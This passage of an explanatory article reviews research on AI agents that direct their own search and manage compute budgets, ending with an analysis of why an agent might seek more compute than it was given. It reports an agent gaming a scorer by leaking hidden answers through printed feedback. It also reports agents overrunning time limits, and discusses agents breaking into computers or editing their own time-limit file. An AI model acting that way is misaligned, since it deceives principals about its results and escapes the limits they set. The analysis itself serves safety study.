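| EvoX | Rule that the system revises if progress stalls | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agent | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | Agent | 1,016 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with $118. But CORAL also lets the agent direct its own search, and it finished behind EvoX and barely ahead of ShinkaEvolve, so agent control can't explain all of AgentDiscover's lead. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute its advantage over CORAL to better context management, since AgentDiscover regularly starts fresh sessions and retrieves past work efficiently from the database.

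AgentDiscover also had the best score on seven of eleven mathematical and systems tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, and tied for the best on the other four. In five past AtCoder programming contests, where the systems spent equal amounts of $120 to $200 per contest, its programs would have placed first among the original human competitors every time, although CORAL scored higher in one of them. In one of the five contests, AgentDiscover matched the human winner's score on a set of public test cases after spending about $22, while the next-best system needed about $73. These costs are estimates from token counts and list prices. Each main result comes from a single run, so small margins may be noise.

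Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined three parts of the design separately:

- **Fresh sessions.** After more than five submissions without improvement, the search was more likely to improve if a new session took over. The researchers drew this from their existing runs, in which the agent often decided when to end a session, so the comparison isn't a randomised one.
- **Parallel agents.** Four agents found good solutions sooner than one, but there was no clear difference at equal spending.
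- **Advice from a second agent.** A "meta agent" reads the records of past sessions and writes advice about how to search. The researchers copied unfinished runs at 15 points and gave only the copies this advice. The next agent beat the previous best score within two submissions in 73% of the copies, against 33% of the originals.

None of these experiments changed who chose the next step. The researchers could test the effect of changing this by keeping the model, database and tools the same and letting the UCT query pick which program to work on. They also haven't analysed which strategies the agent used, so it may be rediscovering the classical rules or doing something different.

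### CORAL

CORAL gives similar freedom to coding agents that run for long periods. An agent decides which past attempts to read, when to test a program, when to submit it and what to write down for later. The harness still periodically prompts the agent to take notes, organise them or reconsider its approach after a stall.

Qu and colleagues compared a single CORAL agent with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on eleven tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 and averaging four runs. CORAL matched or beat all three on every task. It typically needed 5 to 20 scored submissions to reach its final result, while the others needed 60 to 100. However, this count excludes the tests CORAL ran on its own, which it did before 61% of its submissions on a transaction-scheduling task.

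The agent's memory also helped. When the researchers stopped it from creating notes and reusable tools, its result on the kernel builder task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601. Giving a fixed procedure a similar written memory might therefore close part of the gap. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't determine whether letting an agent inspect past attempts itself works better than retrieving them by a fixed rule.

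CORAL's advantage also varies with the setup. When its designers tested it on the kernel builder task, one CORAL agent reached 1,350 cycles and OpenEvolve reached 2,740. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran both systems with a newer model and equal spending, CORAL was only 26 cycles ahead.

### One plain session against elaborate harnesses

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a study from EPFL and Apple, comes closer to isolating the agent's choice. The researchers had agents build machine-learning models for past Kaggle competitions and built up a harness in stages, keeping the agents' model, hardware and time limit the same.

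The largest improvement came from letting the model read files and run code instead of only replying to prompts. The researchers then linked coding sessions into a 24-hour search and tried four rules for choosing where each session would start. Sessions started from the latest solution, the best solution, a solution chosen by an upper-confidence formula, or from scratch. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest average difference was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboards, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

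They then removed the outer search and let one agent work for the whole 24 hours, a design they call Malena. It won medals significantly more often than any of the four rules, although its average percentile did not differ significantly from that of two of them. Malena chose what to try next but not when to stop, because the harness prompted it to continue whenever it ended a turn. Working in a single session also let the agent keep its files and its memory of earlier attempts, so its freedom to choose may not explain the whole difference.

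With the strongest models, Malena did at least as well as four published harnesses, within the margin of error. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the others. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, a harness called MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, though the confidence intervals overlapped. A hand-written procedure may therefore still help a model that can't organise a long search by itself.

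The single session was expensive in tokens because Malena resends its growing history with every call. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that each run with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, one of the other harnesses. Renting the study's hardware for 24 hours would have cost more than either run, but for a principal whose main expense is tokens, the sixfold difference could matter more than the medals.

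### The Meta-Reasoning Agent

If the agent is to direct the search, the designer still has to decide how it should make its choices. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, compared two ways of doing this at Meta. Both use a controller, which decides what to do, and workers, which do it. The Direct Control Agent makes each decision in one model call, with the full history in view. The Meta-Reasoning Agent keeps a short summary of the run, stores full outputs in a separate memory, and divides each decision into four stages:

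1. **Assess.** The controller reads the new results and updates its summary. In a proof, it might note that the main argument looks sound but one lemma is unverified.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma or trying a different proof. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so it can suggest expensive ideas.
3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the options against the remaining budget and picks one.
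4. **Dispatch.** It writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier outputs that they will see, or stops and submits a stored answer.

The third stage is a rough version of the value of computation. The controller makes a judgement in words and doesn't calculate an expected gain. Each stage can take several model calls, and these come out of the same budget as the work itself:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t - w_t, \qquad b_0 = B.$$

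$B$ is the total number of calls allowed, $b_t$ is the number left at the start of cycle $t$, and $c_t$ and $w_t$ are the numbers of calls that the controller and workers use in that cycle. If the controller uses seven calls to assign three workers one call each, the cycle uses ten calls, most of them to decide what the workers should do, and a budget of 100 falls to 90.

With the largest budgets, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher than direct control in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex.

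The extra deliberation can hurt performance when the budget is small. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%. At 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher, with 67.2% to direct control's 65.3%. It did worse than direct control on a set of chess problems, apparently because further checking sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer.

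Although the two agents had equal allowances, the direct-control agent using GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its allowance with every model. Part of the Meta-Reasoning Agent's advantage may come from continuing to work when the other agent chose to stop too early. But making more calls doesn't guarantee a large improvement. With Opus 4.8, the direct-control agent went from 376 calls to 768 as its allowance grew, and its score rose by only 2.6 points. The experiment also changed the summary, the stages and the access to memory together, so its results can't separate their effects.

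### The artifact graph

Dahal and colleagues recorded each run as a graph. Each point is a stored output, or artifact, and an arrow runs from one output to another if the controller supplied the first as context for the second. If one worker writes a proof, another criticises it, and a third uses both to repair the proof, the graph has arrows from the proof to the criticism and from each of them to the repair. Several unconnected points would mean that the agent kept starting over.

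The Meta-Reasoning Agent built on its earlier work much more than direct control did. On a set of olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it produced about twice as many worker outputs as direct control but roughly ten times as many links between them. On one abstract puzzle, direct control made six separate attempts and four short follow-ups, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent made more attempts and combined their results.

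Grading the stored outputs also shows why a run failed. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the run produces one at all, multiplied by the chance that the agent then selects it:

$$\Pr(\text{correct submission}) = \Pr(\text{found}) \times \Pr(\text{submitted} \mid \text{found}).$$

If an agent finds a correct answer in 80% of runs and submits it in three-quarters of those, its success rate is 60%. More searching could help it find correct answers more often, but it needs better judgement to submit more of the ones it finds. On the olympiad proofs with Gemini, when one correct proof was compared with one incorrect proof, the workers' confidence ranked the correct one higher 55% of the time, little better than chance. The controller's verdict did so 88% of the time. The Meta-Reasoning Agent found correct answers more often than direct control in most settings, but it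 wasn't consistently better at choosing among its final candidates.

People can also use the graph to inspect the run later, but it is an incomplete record because a coding worker can read files that the controller never listed as context.

### High scores by unacceptable routes

Most of these tasks have an automatic scorer, which suits both kinds of search. UCT and MAP-Elites can't run without scores, and an agent benefits from quick and frequent feedback. The results are weaker evidence about work such as choosing a research question, where nobody can quickly grade large numbers of attempts. Also, Qu, Farahbakhsh, Dahal, Brilliantov and their colleagues all tested systems they had built themselves. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, for example, ran the rival systems largely at their default settings, and a team knows best how to get good results from its own system.

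A scorer can also reward something other than a solution. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found flaws in several scorers used in earlier research. On a signal-processing task, one program returned an output far too short to be a solution and scored 0.926, well above every legitimate result. After they fixed this flaw, AgentDiscover's score was 0.795. The corrected scorer still gives higher scores to output that is smoother than the signal the programs are supposed to recover. The exact signal scores only 0.727, less than any of the five systems achieved.

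On a load-balancing task, the agent obtained data that the researchers had meant to hide. Its programs printed their inputs, the server returned the printout as feedback, and later programs contained the answers. This raised the score by almost a third, from 0.153 to 0.201. A principal who saw only the score would not have known that the gain came from hidden data.

A fixed procedure can exploit a faulty scorer too, since it keeps whatever scores well. But an agent that can read feedback, write tools and plan across attempts has more ways to find and exploit the fault. Comparing final scores doesn't show whether a system used forbidden data, copied a published result or did something else its principal would have refused.

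### The Bitter Lesson, premise by premise

Farahbakhsh and colleagues support agent-directed search with an argument from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. They argue that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge, and that a search procedure written before the run relies on human knowledge. They add that a capable model can direct the search itself, and will do so better as models improve. They conclude that designers should stop writing search procedures and leave the search to the model.

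The first premise is a generalisation from the history of AI, including chess, where programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. It has a good record, but it is about the long run. An operator with a particular model and $50 to spend needs to know what works now, and the better choice may be a method that other methods will overtake in five years.

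The second premise is weaker than it looks. Sutton names search, along with learning, as a general method that scales with computation, so tree search is an odd example of what he warns against. UCT contains almost no knowledge about the problem, though the grid in MAP-Elites contains more. Agent-directed systems also depend on human design. AgentDiscover notifies the agent when a new session would be cheaper, CORAL prompts the agent to reflect, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent follows four stages that researchers wrote, which improved its results. Gupta and colleagues provide some support for the premise because the most elaborate recipe in their test did worst, but it lost to simpler fixed rules, not to an agent.

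The third premise has the most direct evidence. Brilliantov and colleagues found that a plain session did at least as well as elaborate harnesses with strong models, and less clearly so with a weaker one, as the argument predicts. However, CORAL lost to EvoX on the kernel builder task, so a strong model in charge of its own search doesn't always win. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also haven't compared different models on the same task, so they can't show that the agent's advantage grows as models improve.

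Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite Wolpert and Macready's (1997) theorem that no search strategy is best across all possible problems. The theorem is a reason not to commit to one procedure, but it applies equally to an agent's strategy. An agent can do better only if it recognises something about the particular problem, such as the bug that made four promising attempts fail.

Even if all three premises were true, they would support letting the agent decide what to try next and how to divide its compute, but not how much compute it gets. The agents in these experiments all worked within limits on submissions, time, calls or money that people had set.

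## How well agents judge their own compute needs

An agent that controls its own budget needs to know what it would gain from more compute. This requires predicting how much a task needs, choosing the right kind of resource, and keeping to a given amount. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents were mostly poor at the first two, and their performance on the third depended heavily on the model.

### What extra compute buys

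The benefit of extra compute varies so much that even a careful forecaster would struggle to predict it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They compared a single answer with three ways of using more compute. The model could write two answers and let a fixed rule pick one, write three and pick one itself, or criticise its answer and revise it. On tasks where the model acts in an app or a terminal, the first two methods compared plans instead of finished answers, because the model can't undo its actions. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

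| Type of task | Fixed rule picks (up to 2× the tokens) | Model picks (up to 4×) | Critique and revision (up to 4×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Only two models ran the revision method, and only three ran the others on terminal tasks.

In programming, the models scored 8.6 points lower with the larger allowance than with the smaller one. Most of the losses came from runs in which the model wrote several programs and then failed to return a usable choice. When Yang and colleagues rescored the runs, using the first available program whenever the choice failed, the larger allowance gave a 3.6-point gain instead. Picking the program that passed the most example tests gave a 6.8-point gain without asking the model to judge. In the app workflows,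 the planning stages also failed, so often with two of the five models that the results are weak evidence on whether comparing plans is worthwhile.

A principal could also pay for a better model, which an agent that can only decide how long to keep working can't do. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 with one answer per problem. With three answers and a judging step, it solved 52 at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer, at $0.103 per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the three answers and judging step would cost $0.088 per problem, which would make the comparison closer.

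Extra attempts use especially many tokens when each one involves tools. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, started from ReAct, a standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agent criticise its work and try again raised accuracy from 38.3% to 46.0% but used five times as many tokens. The gain would be smaller in deployment, because the experiment stopped each run as soon as the answer matched the reference, whereas a deployed agent would have to recognise a correct answer for itself. A method that uses fewer tokens, in which the model revises its answer without further tool calls, added less than one point on HotPotQA. On school mathematics problems, it added ten points and used 28% more tokens.

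McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, found that six models answering questions from a document collection gained little after about three searches, with some large exceptions. On the TriviaQA benchmark, DeepSeek V3 answered 71% of questions correctly with three searches and 86% with no limit. An agent that could tell which tasks need more searching would therefore have a real advantage over a fixed cap based on the average.

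### When more compute lowers accuracy

Further work can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues express the effect of revision on accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of its first answers right, and revision corrects 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its correct ones. Revision then gains 4 percentage points of accuracy and loses 8. Revision improves accuracy only if $p < r/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $d$ is the share of correct answers that it spoils. In this example, $p$ would have to be below two-thirds. Revision is therefore more likely to reduce the accuracy of a more accurate model, unless that model also spoils a smaller share of its correct answers.

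Regular self-review caused the clearest loss in the study by Yang and colleagues. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its progress after every two steps of an app workflow, it completed 55 of 160 tasks instead of 78, and the average cost rose from 2 cents to 3. In McCleary and Ghawaly's experiments, three of the six models scored 2.5 to 4.9 points lower on HotpotQA with unlimited searches than with three. Differences of that size could be chance in a sample of about 500 questions, but these models showed no gain from the extra searches.

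Evidence on longer reasoning is similar. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Kapoor and colleagues in which higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. That count includes cases where accuracy stayed the same, so it doesn't show that more reasoning was usually harmful. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's losses on chess problems fit the same pattern.

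### Predicting the need

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how long they will take to do a task. Its 222 tasks range from closed-book questions to programming and automated research. For each task, the agent forecast its time in minutes, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit. The agents tested were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

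The typical forecast of run time was off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Most forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, and this was fairly consistent across short and long tasks. An operator could remove much of the error by dividing Sol's forecasts by three. This wouldn't work for Fable or Astra, whose forecasts were only 1.3 and 1.4 times too high on average. Most of their error was scatter, with some tasks taking much longer than forecast and others much less time.

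Even with a perfect forecast of this kind, a principal would know only when the agent will stop, and the task may need more work than that. In one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when the researchers asked it to work for 15 minutes, and reached 100% when they asked for an hour. An agent that stops too early could predict its stopping time exactly without knowing how much better it would do if it continued.

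Two other projects from 2026 address this decision more directly. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, BAGEN tests whether agents can estimate the resources they still need, and whether they warn the user when a task is unlikely to fit its budget. Calibrate-Then-Act studies when further exploration by an uncertain agent is worth the resources it uses, which is the question the value of computation is meant to answer. Even a warning based on a rough estimate could be useful, since the user could add money, narrow the task or cancel it before the budget ran out.

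### Choosing the right resource

A coding agent whose program has just failed can think harder, look for more information or run tests. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, measured what each option is worth. They froze 194 failed programs for short Python problems and gave copies of each failure to a model with different kinds of help:

- **Computation:** one call, of up to 2,048 tokens, in which the model diagnoses the failure and plans a repair.
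- **Information:** a written specification of what the program must do, including edge cases.
- **Feedback:** a report from running the program on public tests, which lists failing inputs and the expected outputs.

Each kind of help is either present or absent, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations, or cells. In every cell, the model makes one revision under the same instructions and output limit, and the researchers score the revised program on hidden tests. Since the starting failure and the revision step are the same in every cell, any systematic difference between cells comes from the help.

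The value of one resource depends on what else the model has, so Lyu and colleagues average over the possibilities. Let $v(T)$ be the expected share of hidden tests passed when the model has the set of resources $T$. The value of resource $X$ is

$$\beta_X = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{T}\big[v(T \cup \{X\}) - v(T)\big],$$

where $T$ runs over the four possible sets of the other two resources. This average is called the Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power, and the method is called Banzhaf Resource Attribution. The table gives the eight scores for the model Qwen3-14B, worked out from the effects that Lyu and colleagues report.

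| | No other help | Feedback | Information | Feedback and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without planning call | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| With planning call | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Feedback alone raises the score by 0.08. It adds 0.03 if the model already has the specification, adds nothing if the model has made a plan, and slightly lowers the score if the model has both. Its average effect is about 0.026, a third of what a comparison with no help at all would show. The corresponding averages are 0.110 for planning and 0.136 for the specification.

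Information had the highest value for five of the six models tested, and the value of feedback never exceeded 0.033. The value of planning fell from 0.131 for the weakest model to 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was indistinguishable from zero. A strong model that is stuck may therefore need something other than more thinking.

Lyu and colleagues then let four of the models choose one resource before revising. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose feedback in 95% to 100% of cases. On the short problems, all three gained significantly less than they would have by choosing at random. Going by the table, Qwen3-14B would gain about 0.08 by always choosing feedback, 0.14 by choosing at random and 0.18 by always choosing information. GPT-5.6 chose information about half the time and did no worse than random. The researchers call all four frontier models, although Qwen3-14B is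 a small open model.

On 126 failures from real software projects, all four models again gained less than they would have from choosing at random, but the difference was significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2. On these failures, giving the models code retrieved from the project, which an agent can normally get for itself, was worth almost nothing. A specification that described both the required behaviour and the location of the fix was worth 0.05 to 0.10.

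That specification is the main reason to be careful with the result. Another model wrote it with the reference solution in view, so an agent doing real work couldn't get one like it. The closest it could come is to ask the principal what the program should do, and the principal may not know the edge cases either. But the models' choices look poor even if the specification is excluded. On the short problems, a planning call alone helped about twice as much as feedback alone for Qwen3-14B, and more than twice as much for DeepSeek-V3.2.

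Accounting for token use changes the comparison again, because test reports are short. For every thousand tokens added, feedback improved Qwen3-14B's score about three times as much as planning did. Lyu and colleagues scored the choices by improvement alone, so a model that preferred feedback because it used fewer tokens would look worse on their measure than it would to someone paying by the token.

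The experiment also switched off the hidden reasoning that current models normally do before they answer. Using Qwen3-14B's own thinking mode as the computation raised the value of computation only from 0.110 to 0.120, but the researchers don't report whether thinking first would improve the choice of resource. The agent also got only one choice and one revision after each failure. In a longer run, an agent can also use test results to decide when to stop and which version to keep, so feedback could be worth far more than it was here.

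Always requesting information would have beaten the models' own choices on both kinds of task. That rule would still have been wrong in many cases, because for 28% to 45% of failures on the short problems, the best single resource was not the one that was best on average. An agent that could recognise those cases would benefit from being able to choose.

### Keeping to an amount

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents can work for a set time. They removed each task's usual limits and told the agent to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent did each task three times, with a different period each time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. A timer outside the agent's container recorded how long it worked. The typical error below is given as a factor, so working for either 5 or 20 minutes when asked for 10 would count as an error of 2.

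| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in forecasting its own runtime | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical error in working for a requested time | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Astra predicts its own runtime slightly less accurately than Fable, but it keeps to a requested time far better. Keeping to a budget therefore doesn't depend on predicting how much a task needs.

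When asked to work for a set time, Fable mostly took as long as it would have taken without the request. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. In one test, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from there, and answered after 15 minutes. It followed time requests much more closely on open-ended work, such as optimisation, where there is always something left to improve.

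The difference comes mainly from the model. In tests on a subset of tasks with Fable running in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, Astra still adjusted its runtime to the request much more than Fable did. An operator who changes models but keeps the same harness and instructions could therefore see a large change in how well the agent follows a stated budget.

These results come from one run per task and period, with one wording of the instruction and reasoning effort set to maximum. They also concern time, which depends on how fast the provider's servers run. An agent that judges time accurately won't necessarily keep to a token budget. The agents were told to work for the full period, which made it a target, so the results don't show how often an agent would exceed a stated maximum.

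### Keeping time and using time

An agent can finish on time just by checking a clock and stopping at the right moment, but to use the time well it has to keep finding steps worth taking. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks that involved tools. In 11 of them, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end, and in 24 it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. Astra slept in no other runs among the 158 they classified, so this happened in 9% of them.

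On a science question, Fable similarly had an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept calling the clock until the 75 seconds had passed.

Sleeping uses hardly any tokens, but it delays the result and keeps any rented hardware running. Rechecking uses tokens and may find a mistake. An agent can't tell from the instruction alone which the principal would prefer, or whether they would rather have the answer early. According to the theory of metareasoning, the agent should stop if no further step is worth the tokens and time it would take, even though it was told to work for longer. The agent could also stop, report how much time is left, and let the principal decide.

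More time usually didn't improve scores. Between the shortest and longest requests, scores rose on 23% to 25% of tasks and stayed the same on 62% to 64%. Astra worked about 12 times as long and improved on 23% of tasks. A principal who knew only that Astra had used its full hour would therefore have had little basis for judging whether the hour was worthwhile.

Agents also need an external record of what they have used. After its runs, Sol could typically estimate how long it had taken to within 7%, because the transcript contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6. Much of the increase came from short questions, but errors still rose when those were excluded.

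### Showing the agent what remains

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. The researchers limited how many times a ReAct agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro could use each tool. On the BrowseComp benchmark, the agent answered 10.3% of questions correctly with a limit of 10 uses per tool, 10.5% with 30 and 12.6% with 100. With the limit of 100, it left most of the budget unused, making only about 14 searches on average before it answered or gave up. The researchers conclude that a larger budget alone doesn't help, although their figures show a small gain.

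The Budget Tracker adds a short message after each tool result stating how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. It also gives the agent initial guidelines for searching with a large or small budget. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls, the same model answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker, it needed a limit of 100 calls and 9.9 cents per question to reach 12.6%.

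The tracker made the agent use slightly more of a small budget. At a limit of 10, average searches per question rose from 7.9 to 8.5, and pages opened rose from 0.6 to 1.1. At a limit of 100, accuracy improved by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Several of these gains are within the variation between repeated runs, but their consistency suggests a real effect. Liu and colleagues added the tracker and the guidelines together, so part of the benefit may come from the guidelines.

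An agent that can see its budget still may not know whether its answer is right. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which makes the agent keep a plan and check each proposed answer against every condition in the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the agent accepts the answer, continues with the same lead or tries another. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly.

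Much of that improvement came from overruling the agent's decision to stop. Even after BATS accepts an answer, it keeps starting new attempts until one of the tool budgets runs out, and then a model picks the best answer. When the researchers let it stop at the first accepted answer, accuracy was 18.7%. Removing the checking step as well lowered accuracy to 15.4%. The single ReAct run, which scored 12.6%, didn't use its whole budget, which partly explains the gap between it and BATS. On a sample of 200 questions, Liu and colleagues also ran ReAct repeatedly with the same budget as BATS and took the most common answer. BATS still did better at every budget they tried.

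### A controller that rations each step

Instead of telling the agent its budget, a designer can let an outer program decide how to use it. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller that chooses before every step whether the agent should search, break the question into parts or answer. It gives each possible action $k$ a score:

$$r(k) = \frac{\max\{0,\ \hat{\Delta}(k) + \Psi(k) - \Pi(k)\}}{d(k) + \epsilon}.$$

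$\hat{\Delta}(k)$ is a critic's estimate of the progress the action would bring. $\Psi(k)$ adjusts for signs such as repeated searches or an answer that seems premature. $\Pi(k)$ penalizes further searching when little budget is left, $d(k)$ is the expected cost, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The controller applies a few safeguards, such as a minimum amount of searching for complex questions, and then picks the action with the highest score.

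This is a practical version of the value of computation, but it divides the benefit by the resources used instead of subtracting them. A ratio suits a run with a fixed budget, where the goal is the most progress per unit of budget and nobody has specified how much unspent budget is worth. The controller calculates the score from fixed weights, so it doesn't need an extra model call to decide.

Fang and colleagues tested the controller on four question sets, with limits of one to three tool calls and 100 to 500 output tokens. They counted any run that broke a limit as a failure. With the model Qwen3-32B, the controller beat BATS in 10 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and its gains were clearest on the smaller budgets. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the results were mixed, and BATS or the underlying search method without the controller often led at higher budgets.

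The penalty for a shrinking budget mattered most. In one test, the complete system averaged 0.52 across the four question sets on an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Without the penalty, it averaged 0.38, below the underlying search method's score of about 0.41. But in a separate comparison, the complete system beat that method by only 6% to 18%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

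Even with the controller, a larger budget sometimes made answers worse. On Bamboogle, one of the four question sets, the score fell from 0.60 with two tool calls and 300 tokens to 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens.

The comparison with BATS also covers only very short searches. Liu and colleagues gave BATS up to 100 uses of each tool, enough to abandon a poor lead and start again. An agent with three calls has little room to do this. On a long run, the controller's critic would have to detect progress over many steps. The controller's weights, which its designers chose for short question-answering, also might not suit a task such as speeding up a program.

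## Why an agent may seek more compute than it was given

An agent can exceed its compute budget because it misjudges what the task needs, or because exceeding the budget would help it reach its goal. Better forecasts, a running count of the compute left, or a corrected price for compute can fix a misjudgement. But an agent with a reason to exceed its budget still has that reason when its information is perfect, and better information may help it do so.

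Misjudgements tend to go in both directions. Fable 5.1, for example, overran short time requests and stopped early on long ones. That looks like poor timekeeping, since an agent that wanted more time would have no reason to stop early. But an agent that keeps time accurately may still have a motive to overrun. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that an agent's ability to reason about its limits need not match its willingness to follow instructions about them.

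A motive in this sense is a reason that follows from the agent's goal and situation, and it involves no feelings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" for this reason. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he remarks that nobody would normally say a person has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so serves many of that person's goals.

### The instrumental argument

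The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it a more cautious form four years later. Applied to compute, it has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well they advance its goal.
2. More computation would advance that goal.
3. The agent can recognise this and has some way to get more.
4. Nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain.

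If all four hold, the agent has a reason to get more compute than its principal allowed, whatever its goal happens to be.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computation to choose its moves, and its goal gives no weight to anything but chess, so Omohundro concludes that it would have a reason to break into other computers. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, he says that such a system would treat barriers that stop it from rewriting its own code as problems to solve. The same reasoning applies to a compute cap.

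Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things that would raise their chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. His list includes better cognition and more resources. Compute is a resource, and it also improves cognition by letting a system think faster and for longer.

### Where the argument can fail

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, rejects the idea that a program would pursue its goal by any available means. It argues that a chess program searches among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider a burglary. The argument holds for chess programs and for systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which the model can only propose a new program. But an agent with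 a command line can take a much wider range of actions, which may include editing the file that contains its own time limit.

A language-model agent lacks the explicit goal that Omohundro assumes. Its behaviour comes from training and instructions, and it may respect a limit because its training favoured doing so. Omohundro's argument applies to the extent that the agent acts as if it were choosing whatever works best. Training that rewards only success on the task would make it more likely to act this way.

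The claim that more computation helps almost any goal is also open to dispute. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, concludes that we shouldn't give an agent with randomly selected desires better than even odds of making choices that improve its own cognition or acquire resources. This weakens the general claim, but it matters less for an agent with a known task, because people can ask directly whether more attempts would raise its score. Often they wouldn't, since working longer usually left scores unchanged in the AgentTime tests.

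Bostrom accepts some limits of this kind. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little extra intelligence of its own, and an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes time and effort to acquire. He also expects that more intelligent agents will be more likely to recognise what would help them. Today's agents judge their compute needs badly, so they may miss chances to benefit from more compute, but more capable agents would miss fewer.

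Much of the dispute is over whether an agent that would benefit from more compute will try to get it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that infer power-seeking from the usefulness of power to agents with many different goals. More compute may be useful to an agent but not worth the effort of getting it, or getting it may conflict with something the agent values more. An agent that gives enough weight to its principal's instructions would keep to its compute limit. Omohundro's definition allows for this, because it describes drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument is best read as a warning about agents whose designers reward only success.

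### What a looser cap is worth

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent can tell when one has worked. Its chance of success within $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

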